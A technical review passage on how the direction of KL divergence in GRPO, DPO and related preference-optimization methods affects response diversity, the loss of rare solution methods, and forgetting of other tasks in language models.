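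MaxRL makes a small change to GRPO's code, dividing each response's score by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. In tests on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using four mathematics benchmarks each, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the starting model and GRPO in 7 of 8 cases. GRPO's performance declined at large k, as in the earlier studies. Since both methods used the same data and number of samples, this decline comes at least partly from GRPO's objective rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

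MaxRL helps less with rare methods than with hard problems. It gives all correct responses to the same problem the same score, so a counting argument gets no advantage over a more common induction proof. Its higher pass@k shows that the model can solve more problems, but the model may still solve each of them in fewer ways.

The effect of RLVR also depends on the training that came before it. Zhou and Li used six mathematics benchmarks to measure how varied a model's first calculation was. When RLVR directly followed pretraining in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.06 to 0.74, and pass@64 stayed at about 76%. In an Olmo 3 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and DPO, RLVR lowered the entropy only from 1.27 to 1.14, and pass@64 rose from 78% to 83%.

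### Is the reverse KL penalty responsible?

Models also narrow without a KL penalty, so narrowing alone doesn't show that the penalty is responsible. Olmo 3's RLVR stage has no KL penalty, yet Karouzos and colleagues found that in the Instruct line this stage alone removed 37% of the original variety on GSM8K. DAPO, which lost 61 olympiad problems in the experiment above, also omits the penalty in its published recipe. In Olmo's Think line, however, the RLVR stage slightly increased variety. The direction of the KL penalty can't explain these different outcomes, because none of these recipes includes one.

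ProRL did use a KL penalty and still lost 175 problems, but this is limited evidence about reverse KL. Its developers periodically replaced the reference with the current model, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back toward skills it had already lost. ProRL also builds on GRPO, whose usual penalty acts more like forward KL than reverse KL. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they compare complete training recipes and can't say which component causes the losses.

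DPO's loss includes a reverse KL penalty, so the 23 points of variety that DPO removed from the Instruct line are more relevant to the effect of reverse KL. But DPO removed only 4 points from the Think line, which shows that the size of the drop depends heavily on the data and on how much variety earlier stages left. We can't tell from either figure what DPO would have done with a different divergence.

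The plausible criticism of reverse KL is that it fails to prevent a loss caused by reward maximization and limited sampling. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* lists a strong KL penalty among the usual remedies and reports that collapse persists even with careful tuning. Testing this criticism requires changing the penalty while keeping the model, data, reward and number of samples the same, which none of the loss measurements above does.

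### Rare skills under RLHF

The evidence is thinnest for RLHF with a learned reward model, the setting most closely associated with the reverse KL penalty. Badhe and colleagues write that RLHF teaches models to hedge on obscure questions or adopt a generic style that omits rare details, but their paper is a survey of other people's results and mainly concerns facts that are rare in the training data. A model can still usually give such a fact when asked. Kirk and colleagues measured overall variety, and the Olmo models used DPO instead of a reward model. There seem to be almost no direct measurements of how RLHF affects a skill with a probability of 1% or less.

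Ordinary tests miss these losses partly because no program can recognize most of the skills. A checker can tell whether a Countdown solution is valid, but somebody has to read a condolence letter to decide whether it is in plain, slightly old-fashioned prose. Generating enough samples would be manageable. In 1,000 responses to one prompt, a skill at 1% appears about ten times, and after a fall to 0.1% it appears about once, which is a clear difference. But with 50 prompts and two models, somebody would have to classify 100,000 letters. Scoring stored responses would halve the reading, because only the starting model's letters need labels. The probability of each of the 500 or so rare letters could then be computed directly under the trained model, and the same 500 could be reused to compare every value of β and every divergence.

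## Can mode-seeking training protect old skills?

Reinforcement learning (RL) often preserves a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. The evidence suggests that this depends more on the training data and the size of the updates than on the direction of the KL divergence. Some researchers, however, credit mode-seeking reverse KL, and if they are right, replacing it could make models lose more skills. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy on other tasks, and a model can maintain that accuracy while losing rare methods for solving the problems it trains on.

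### Supervised fine-tuning against GRPO

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen and colleagues of the overtraining study) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve Countdown puzzles. The researchers then tested it on the other two tasks, on the MATH benchmark and on two safety tests. They compared GRPO at β = 0.05 with supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

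In the results for the two larger models, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task and the drop is the average fall on the others, both in percentage points:

| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
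| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO lost less in all six cases and also gained more in three of them. A negative drop means the other tasks improved slightly.

Going by the textbook labels, we would expect the opposite result, with mode-seeking training losing more old skills. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL between the demonstrations and the model, which should make the model cover every mode. RL with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to the tilted distribution, which should make the model settle on a few modes.

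### Why does a second peak reverse the result?

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in a simulation with bell curves. The target distribution had an old peak at −3, which represented existing knowledge and held 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, which represented the new task and held the other 25%. They measured how much of each peak the policy covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped training once coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

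In the first experiment, the policy had a single peak, which started on top of the old one. Training with forward KL lost 0.64 of the old peak, and training with reverse KL lost 0.70. A single curve can only reach the new peak by moving or widening, and either way it loses most of the old one. Forward KL lost slightly less because it widened the curve across the gap between the two peaks.

In the next test, the policy had two peaks, one near the old target peak with 75% of the probability and a spare one at 0.5 with 25%. This time, training with forward KL lost 0.12 of the old peak, while training with reverse KL lost almost none of it.

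With a spare peak, the old peak no longer has to move, because the spare peak can move to 3.5 by itself. But forward KL training used only samples from the new peak, nearly all of which are closer to the spare peak. Training therefore enlarges the spare peak as well as moving it, and the extra probability has to come from the old peak. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that when the peaks don't overlap, this loss contains the term −ln(1 − b), where b is the old peak's share. At b = 0.75 the term is 1.39 nats, and it reaches zero only when the old peak has disappeared.

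Reverse KL instead uses samples from the policy, and three quarters of them come from the old peak. The policy and the target nearly agree there, so those samples change the policy little. The policy's two peaks also have the same shares as the target's, 75% and 25%, so training only has to move the spare peak.

This protection depends on a target that contains the old peak. If the target were the new peak alone, the best policy under reverse KL would be too. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) raise this issue in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* about the proofs by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, which fit forward KL to new data only and reverse KL to a mixture of old and new. The comparison therefore changes both the target and the direction of the KL. Forward KL would keep the old peak at 75% if its target were the full mixture. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if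 old samples make up a fraction λ of the training data, the best policy under forward KL gives the old peak a share of λ.

The simulation also favors reverse KL by starting with a spare peak of the right size fairly close to the new one. When Chen and colleagues moved these two peaks farther apart, reverse KL began to lose the old peak as well. The learning rates also differed, at 0.15 for forward KL and 0.01 for reverse KL, because forward KL failed to learn the new peak at 0.01.

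### Does the KL penalty protect the other tasks?

Chen and colleagues repeated their GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance between gains and drops was similar to that at β = 0.05, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. So the penalty can't be the main reason that GRPO preserved performance on the other tasks. The explanation based on reverse KL also becomes less exact at β = 0, because the formula for the tilted distribution divides by β.

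They credit on-policy data instead, meaning responses that the current model generates during training. To test this, they ran supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, generating new ones before each pass over the data. The Qwen models were at least as accurate on the target task as with ordinary fine-tuning, and lost little or no accuracy on other tasks. When the starting model generated all the responses in advance, performance on other tasks dropped severely.

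This experiment is evidence against the mode-seeking explanation, although Chen and colleagues connect its result to that explanation. Fine-tuning on fresh responses uses the ordinary supervised loss, which is a forward KL to those responses at each step. The experiment changed only the source of the data, not the loss function.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer science questions. They compared four methods, none with a KL penalty. GRPO and a simpler method, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own fresh, correct answers, preserved other skills better than two methods that used fixed data from other models. One of the fixed-data methods also trained on wrong answers, as GRPO does, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain GRPO's advantage.

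### What does RL's Razor show about direction?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that many policies can solve a new task and that on-policy RL tends to find one close to the starting model. They call this tendency RL's Razor. They also report that forgetting on other tasks tracks the forward KL to the reference, KL(π₀ || π), where π₀ is the starting model and the KL is measured on prompts from the new task.

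Their cleanest test used a small neural network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies were equally accurate. A curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one based on reverse KL explained 93%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

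The small gap between 96% and 93% is a weak reason to prefer forward KL, and a good predictor of forgetting may not be a good penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory uses reverse KL instead. They prove that, under certain conditions, RL with rewards of 1 and 0 converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π || π₀).

If the model can represent any distribution over responses, the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in reverse KL is the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to correct responses. Forward KL would choose the same proportions among correct responses, because for any given error rate, both divergences are smallest when correct and wrong responses each keep their original relative odds within their own group.

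In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could compute these ideal proportions. They drew training labels from them and ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses a forward KL loss. Once its target was close to the starting model, supervised fine-tuning preserved more of the clothing skill than RL did.

The theorem does not guarantee that RL preserves rare methods. The filtered model keeps all of them, but the proof requires each update to fit the reweighted responses almost exactly. A normal gradient step goes only part of the way and favors responses that are already common, so RL can stay close to the starting model overall and still lose a rare method, as in the earlier example with one score per response.

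### Forward KL to what?

Supervised fine-tuning and a forward KL penalty use the same direction of KL, but fine-tuning compares the policy with the demonstrations, while the penalty compares it with the reference, which contains the old behavior.

Suppose the reference proves a theorem by induction 99% of the time and by a counting argument 1% of the time, and a teacher's demonstrations only use induction. If nothing else differs, the divergences for keeping or dropping the counting argument are:

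| Divergence | Counting kept at 1% | Counting dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, policy compared with teacher | 0.010 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, policy compared with teacher | infinite | 0 |
| Forward KL, policy compared with reference | 0 | infinite |
| Reverse KL, policy compared with reference | 0 | 0.010 |

Minimizing KL divergence between the model and the teacher favors dropping the counting argument in either direction, but reverse KL does so much more strongly. Minimizing KL divergence between the model and the reference favors keeping it in either direction, and forward KL does so more strongly. Evidence that fine-tuning on a teacher's responses damages old skills is therefore not evidence that a forward KL penalty toward the reference would.

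RL looks protective in this comparison because its target, the tilted distribution, reweights responses the reference model already produces. Correct counting arguments therefore remain in the target, whereas a teacher's responses may not include them.

Demonstrations can also contain preferences unrelated to correctness. Liang and colleagues give the example of answering 2 + 2 with "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". A reward for correctness gives all three the same score, while supervised fine-tuning learns whichever form the teacher prefers. They prove that in a simple linear classifier, learning such a preference can cause errors on a task the model had mastered, even if every demonstration is correct. In their setup, RL avoids those errors if the model starts with no preference among the forms and training uses exact gradients. This explains some forgetting without relying on mode-seeking,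 though the result covers only a very simple kind of model.

### Skills on other prompts and modes on the same prompt

A language model has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt. When Countdown training lowers accuracy on MATH, the model has changed its behavior on prompts that weren't in the training data. The model uses the same parameters for both sets of prompts, so an update for one can disrupt its responses to the other. A KL penalty computed on Countdown prompts, whether forward or reverse, doesn't compare the policies on MATH prompts.

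On a trained problem, by contrast, a counting argument competes directly with induction for probability, and the penalty does compare the two policies. The bell-curve simulation resembles this situation because both peaks belong to one distribution. But Chen and colleagues used it to explain losses on other tasks, where the old and new skills needn't compete for probability on any prompt.

Their tests would also miss most losses of rare skills, because they measured accuracy, whereas the studies that found support shrinkage took hundreds or thousands of samples. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such losses either. If the share of responses using a particular method falls from 1% to 0.01%, forward KL on that prompt rises by only 0.036 nats, while the smallest divergence Chen and colleagues report for GRPO is 0.4.

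The clearest evidence that the two kinds of loss have different causes comes from distillation, where a small model learns to match a larger one's token probabilities. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way and separately varied the direction of the KL divergence between student and teacher, the learning rate, and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

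The learning rate had by far the largest effect on other tasks. At the lower rate, average scores changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but at five times that rate they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Training on text written by the student did not consistently protect these scores.

The direction of KL did matter on the trained Countdown task. When the students wrote their own training text, forward and reverse KL produced similar pass@1, but forward KL produced higher pass@10. Piskorz and colleagues found the same difference in Qwen models. These results fit the idea that direction affects variety on trained prompts more than skills elsewhere. However, the KL was measured against a teacher instead of a reference model, and ten attempts provide little information about a skill that appears 1% of the time.

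RL can also reduce variety on prompts outside its training domain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems only. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to sort the responses by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after, with declines on all six benchmarks and the sharpest on programming. On one programming question, the starting model used three strategies, while the trained model used the same strategy in all 16 responses.

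The same training improved some skills outside mathematics and damaged others, so RL doesn't reliably preserve those skills either. It can also widen the range of problems a model solves. On BoxNet, a puzzle the starting model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

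### Where the findings still conflict

Researchers still disagree about whether on-policy data protects other tasks or whether the supervised runs simply used poor settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the Llama 8B comparison on MMLU, where Chen and colleagues had found the largest drop:

| Training on MMLU | Gain | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
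| Fine-tuning, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| GRPO | +12.0 | −1.2 |

Changing two settings prevented all of the loss of old skills, even though the training data still came from another model and the training objective was still forward KL to that data. On IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter model also lost about as little with well-tuned fine-tuning as with GRPO, although GRPO gained more. GRPO kept an advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where scores on the two tasks fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 and 3.9 for fine-tuning.

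Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate when fine-tuning on the starting model's own responses. The model forgot less, but it also learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues' lower rate may have worked because they also used smaller batches, which allow more updates per pass. But poor tuning doesn't easily explain the results of Shenfeld and colleagues. They tried a range of learning rates for both RL and fine-tuning, and several batch sizes for fine-tuning, and still found that RL preserved more of the model's old skills.

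The link between KL and forgetting is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL to the starting model and the drop on other tasks, so KL explained about 27% of the variation. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for MMLU on the starting model's own responses, the KL was 39 and the drop was 34.6 points. Fine-tuning on the larger model's responses gave a higher KL, 48, but a smaller drop, 28.9 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise reports an RL model that kept more of its earlier skills than a fine-tuned model, even though its KL divergence was larger.

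The 34.6-point drop is particularly hard to reconcile with RL's Razor, because correct responses from the starting model are samples from the filtered model, the kind of target that preserved the most in the digit experiment. Repeated training on at most five stored responses per question may teach the model those responses instead of the whole distribution. The learning rate may also explain the drop, since these runs used 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate at which Joshi and colleagues avoided the loss in the larger model.

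None of these experiments replaces a reverse KL penalty to the reference with a forward one. Chen and colleagues only switched the penalty on and off, and Shenfeld and colleagues left it out of their language-model runs. The work on DPH-RL comes closer. It adds forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties to RLVR and includes tests outside the training domain.

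## How are other divergences built into preference optimization?

Methods like DPO can use a different divergence in the penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, or in the fit, which measures how far the policy still is from the tilted distribution it is supposed to reach. f-DPO changes the penalty, and in its experiments the alternatives to reverse KL gave more varied wording but lower accuracy on preference pairs. Several later methods change the fit. Papers use the terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" for both the penalty and the fit, which has led to a dispute about whether DPO uses forward or reverse KL.

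### Why does the normalizing constant cancel?

Under a reverse KL penalty, DPO writes the reward as

r(y) = β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z.

Z is a sum over far too many responses to compute, but it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang and colleagues look for a similar formula for other f-divergences. They start from π = π_ref·(f′)⁻¹(r/β)/Z, which gives r = β·f′(Z·π/π_ref). With reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm, so log Z is a separate term and cancels as before when one reward is subtracted from another. With forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, so the difference between two rewards still contains Z.

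That starting expression is inconvenient, and for most divergences it is also wrong. Under forward KL, it multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to 1/r, so a response with reward 1 would get twice the multiplier of a better response with reward 2.

The correct derivation maximizes E[r] − β·D_f(π, π_ref) under two constraints: the probabilities must add up to 1, and none may be negative. At the optimum, every response satisfies

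r(y) = β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ − a(y).

The term λ comes from the first constraint and is the same for every response, so it cancels just as log Z did. The term a(y) comes from the second constraint and can differ between responses, but it is zero for any response with positive probability.

The theorem in *Beyond Reverse KL* therefore requires that 0 lie outside the domain of f′ (and that f′ be invertible). For the usual divergences this means that the slope of f goes to minus infinity at 0, the same condition that stops the best policy from dropping any response the reference can give. Every a(y) is then zero, which leaves

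r(y) = β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 all meet the condition, but chi-squared doesn't, so under it the best policy can give a poor response a probability of exactly zero. Every reward below some threshold leads to the same zero, so the reward can't be recovered from the policy.

### One preference pair under four penalties

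Write ρ for the ratio π/π_ref of a response. The f-DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l is then

−log σ( β·f′(ρ_w) − β·f′(ρ_l) ).

The expression inside σ is the reward margin that the policy implies, and σ turns it into a predicted share of people who prefer y_w. The table gives the margin at β = 0.1, using the textbook generators from *Beyond Reverse KL*, after two different changes to the policy:

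| Penalty | Margin divided by β | Preferred response 100 times likelier | Rejected response 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln ρ_w − ln ρ_l | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln[ρ_w/(1 + ρ_w)] − ln[ρ_l/(1 + ρ_l)] | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| α = 0.5 | 2/√ρ_l − 2/√ρ_w | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| Forward KL | 1/ρ_l − 1/ρ_w | 0.10 | 9.90 |

Under reverse KL, making the preferred response more likely and making the rejected one less likely count equally toward the margin. Under forward KL, raising the preferred response's probability can add at most β to the margin, while lowering the rejected response's probability can add any amount, so a fairly small cut in the latter is enough to produce a large margin.

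In the earlier case, 80% of people prefer one of two responses that the reference gives equally often, and the loss is lowest when the margin is ln 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, reverse KL reaches that margin only when the probability of the less popular response has fallen to 0.0001%. With α = 0.5 the probability falls to 0.9%, and with forward KL it falls to 3.5%, which is still high enough for the response to turn up in a few dozen samples.

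Surprisingly, the less popular response falls to 0.00003% under Jensen–Shannon, lower than under reverse KL, because Jensen–Shannon's textbook generator penalizes small changes only half as strongly. Doubling β to compensate raises the figure to 0.03%. Switching from reverse KL to Jensen–Shannon in f-DPO without changing β may therefore give minority answers less protection.

All of this applies only to responses in the training data, because the f-DPO loss evaluates the divergence only through the policy-to-reference probability ratios of y_w and y_l. Suppose the reference model proves a theorem by a counting argument 1% of the time, and the dataset has one pair of responses sampled from it for that theorem. The pair has about a 2% chance of including a counting argument. In the other 98% of cases, no generator directly penalizes the policy for dropping the method, not even forward KL, which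 has an infinite penalty for deletion. Whether the policy keeps the method then depends on how the network generalizes from other pairs.

The direction of the penalty also matters when there are several references. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties acts like a single penalty toward the geometric mean of the references. With forward KL, the same algebra gives their ordinary average. Suppose two equally weighted references use a method 1% and 0.0001% of the time. The geometric mean is about 0.01%, while the ordinary average is about 0.5%. A developer who wants to combine the rare skills of several models would do much better with forward KL.

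### What did the f-DPO experiments find?

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on models that are small by current standards. In one set, GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone, with rewards from a sentiment classifier. With β fixed at 0.1, reverse KL gave the lowest entropy, forward KL gave the highest, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between. f-DPO also reached a given reward with less divergence from the reference than PPO.

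The other main set used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. For each test prompt the researchers drew 25 responses at a temperature of 1:

| Penalty | Accuracy on preference pairs | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
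| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the responses overlaps, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, so a higher score means more variety. Variety increases from reverse to forward KL on both measures, as it does on entropy.

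But accuracy falls almost as steadily, and forward KL's 54.3% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. A model that has learned little from the preference data should still have most of its original variety. The table doesn't include the model from before preference training, so we can't tell from it whether forward KL preserves variety or just slows learning. A fairer test would tune β for each penalty until the accuracies matched.

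Sampling temperature also had a much larger effect on diversity than the choice of penalty. Moving from reverse to forward KL raised distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.210. Keeping reverse KL and increasing the temperature from 1 to 1.4 raised distinct-2 to 0.657, although higher temperatures usually also reduced quality somewhat.

These measurements provide almost no information about rare skills. They count words, so two paraphrases of the same induction proof look varied. A method with a probability of 1% has only a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 25 responses. The researchers also sampled with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which can remove such a method.

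Accuracy on preference pairs is different from answer quality. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the Jensen–Shannon model did better than the reverse KL model.

### Why was PPO less stable?

PPO normally subtracts the penalty from the reward of each sampled response. Wang and colleagues found that this made training unstable with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. They attribute the instability to the wide range of penalty values, which PPO's value network has to predict. If a response is 100 times less likely under the trained model than under the reference model, reverse KL adds 4.6β to its reward, while Jensen–Shannon subtracts 64β and forward KL subtracts 461β.

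Their explanation also leaves out a problem with the signs of the penalties. A penalty meant to preserve rare responses should reward the policy for producing one, but of the three, only reverse KL does. This happens because the gradient omits the change in the penalty itself, as it does when code puts the k3 estimator in the reward. The omitted part averages to zero for reverse KL but not for the other two.

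Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences worked better with the penalty as a separate loss term than as part of the reward. The poor results with the penalty in the reward are therefore evidence about that implementation, not about forward KL itself.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Some researchers change the penalty for the opposite reason, to stop the policy from making unusual responses too common. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that reverse KL is too weak to prevent over-optimization, in which the policy exploits errors in what it has learned about people's preferences.

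Their method adds a chi-squared penalty to the reverse KL penalty. The generator is ½(u − 1)² + u ln u, and its slope is u + ln u. The implementation changes one line of DPO, replacing ln ρ with ρ + ln ρ (they also clip the margin). The KL term is needed because chi-squared alone fails the condition of the f-DPO theorem, but its weight can be very small without affecting their guarantee.

The effect on margins is roughly the opposite of forward KL's. At β = 0.1, making the preferred response 100 times more likely gives a margin of 10.4, while making the rejected one 100 times less likely gives only 0.56. A large margin therefore doesn't require making any response vastly more common.

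If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under reverse KL can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the chi-squared term, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues prove that, in return for the tighter limit, the amount of data needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data covers that policy, not on how well it covers the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

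The mixed penalty helps protect against a flawed reward, but it also limits the use of good methods that are rare. Suppose a method with a reference probability of 1% always succeeds and the common method always fails. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the rare method 99.6% of the time under reverse KL but only 8.7% of the time under the mixed penalty.

The mixture doesn't protect unpopular methods, because its lower limit on π/π_ref is about exp(−R/β), as under reverse KL. If a method has 1% probability under π_ref and scores 0.1 less than the common one, reverse KL at β = 0.1 leaves it at 0.37%. The mixture leaves it at 0.28%, with β halved so that the two penalties are equally strong for small changes.

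### Splitting the penalty into entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues argue that a single β shouldn't control both the entropy and the cross-entropy in reverse KL, which suggests giving the entropy a larger weight. But in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) mostly gave it a smaller one.

They call their method H-DPO. With w as the weight on the entropy (they call it α, but it has nothing to do with α-divergences), the best policy is

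π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/w)·exp(r(y)/(wβ)).

Ordinary DPO has w = 1. Changing w only requires multiplying the policy's log-probabilities in the DPO loss by wβ instead of β.

Unlike the penalties in f-DPO, this one changes the odds between responses with equal rewards. Consider two equally good methods, each represented by a single response, with reference probabilities of 99% and 1%:

| Entropy weight w | Rare method under the best policy |
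|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32% |
| 0.9 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 1.5% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% |

A larger w can also offset the typicality bias in learned rewards. If the reward includes a bonus of a·log π_ref, setting w = 1 + a/β cancels it exactly, which no f-divergence penalty can do. But w treats all improbable responses alike, so rare mistakes become more common along with rare skills unless the reward penalizes the mistakes.

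Omura and colleagues wanted a smaller w because they consider reverse KL not mode-seeking enough. When they fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked target by minimizing reverse KL, the curve spread over both peaks. Whether such a fit drops a peak depends on the target, and in the textbook example, where it does, the peaks are far apart. If the peaks are at −1.5 and +1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.7 has a reverse KL of about 0.07, while a curve matching one peak has about 0.53. The target is still fairly high between the peaks, so covering the gap adds little to the reverse KL.

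They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with values of w from 0.8 to 1.2. At a temperature of 1, entropy rose from 0.98 at w = 0.8 to 1.32 at w = 1 and 1.72 at w = 1.2, and the measures of wording moved the same way. Average scores on GSM8K were 26.4% at w = 1 and 28.8% at w = 0.9, but the standard deviation across three runs was about 2 points, so the gain may be noise. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, scores were 28.8% at w = 1 and 30.7% at w = 0.95, with much less variation between runs.

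The H-DPO experiments measured pass@k at several temperatures, so they also come closer to testing rare skills than the f-DPO experiments do. On GSM8K, values of w below 1 generally did better than ordinary DPO. On HumanEval, small values of w made almost no difference when k was large, and w = 1.1 did best beyond 100 attempts. That fits the idea that extra entropy helps with solutions the model seldom finds. But the experiments can't show which skills H-DPO or DPO lost, because they count solved problems, not the ways of solving them, and compare H-DPO with DPO rather than with the model before preference training.

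### Is DPO a forward or a reverse KL method?

DPO uses a reverse KL penalty toward the reference and something close to a forward KL fit to the target. The fit comes from the loss, which matches predicted preferences to observed ones. If a share p of people prefer y_w and the policy implies a share q, the average loss is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q).

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence from the observed shares to the predicted ones, with the target first.

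*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) extends this from pairs to whole distributions. It considers a version of DPO that compares many responses from the reference at once and weights them by reward instead of picking a winner. As the number of responses grows, the gradient becomes that of KL(π* || π), the forward KL to the tilted distribution, whereas RLHF minimizes KL(π || π*). The theorem applies to this generalization rather than to ordinary DPO, which uses two responses and one winner.

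Papers differ on which direction of KL they call reverse. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, say DPO minimizes reverse KL, but their formula is KL(π* || π), which is usually called forward KL. They use the opposite name because they write the policy as the first argument of every f-divergence, and they note in a footnote that other papers do this differently. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators that shares three authors with *f-PO*, calls the same divergence forward KL.

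*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, calling forward KL the wrong direction for DPO. That is too strong, since the direction matters only if the model can't represent the tilted distribution or training doesn't reach it. Ji and colleagues do argue that language models can't represent it in general, for reasons similar to Dymetman's.

### Reversing the fit

Ji and colleagues propose EXO, which swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence. For each preference pair, it minimizes the divergence from the policy's predicted shares to the label. This divergence would be infinite if the label gave the winner 100%, so EXO gives the winner 1 − ε and the loser ε.

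On a Reddit summarization task with Pythia 2.8B, EXO's summaries beat the starting model's 83% of the time in GPT-4 evaluations, compared with 57% for DPO's. When both methods learned from a reward model instead, EXO's win rate was 88.5% and DPO's was 70%, while PPO's was 77%. EXO and DPO used the same hyperparameters in the main comparison, which may have suited one better than the other.

One analysis drew 256 responses to a single film-review prompt from the starting model and compared their probabilities under DPO, EXO and the optimal policy. EXO closely matched the optimal policy on the responses the starting model was most likely to give, while DPO gave too much probability to the least likely ones. A forward KL fit may therefore keep more of the tail than the optimal policy does, which would preserve rare skills and rare mistakes equally. However, a single prompt is limited evidence,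 and a response may be improbable simply because it is long.

EXO's smoothed labels also affect minority preferences, even when the model is flexible enough to fit any margin. Suppose 80% of people prefer one kind of response and ε is 0.01. DPO's average loss over the labels is lowest at a margin of ln 4, which correctly implies a share of 80%. EXO's is lowest at 0.6·ln 99, or 2.76, which implies 94%. With β = 0.1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference, the odds against the less popular one are about a million to one under DPO and nearly a trillion to one under EXO. A different ε could correct this for one level of disagreement but not for all.

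### f-PO

f-PO generalizes both methods by allowing any f-divergence in the fit. With q as the share that the policy predicts will prefer the winner, its loss for a pair is

(1 − ε)·f(q/(1 − ε)) + ε·f((1 − q)/ε).

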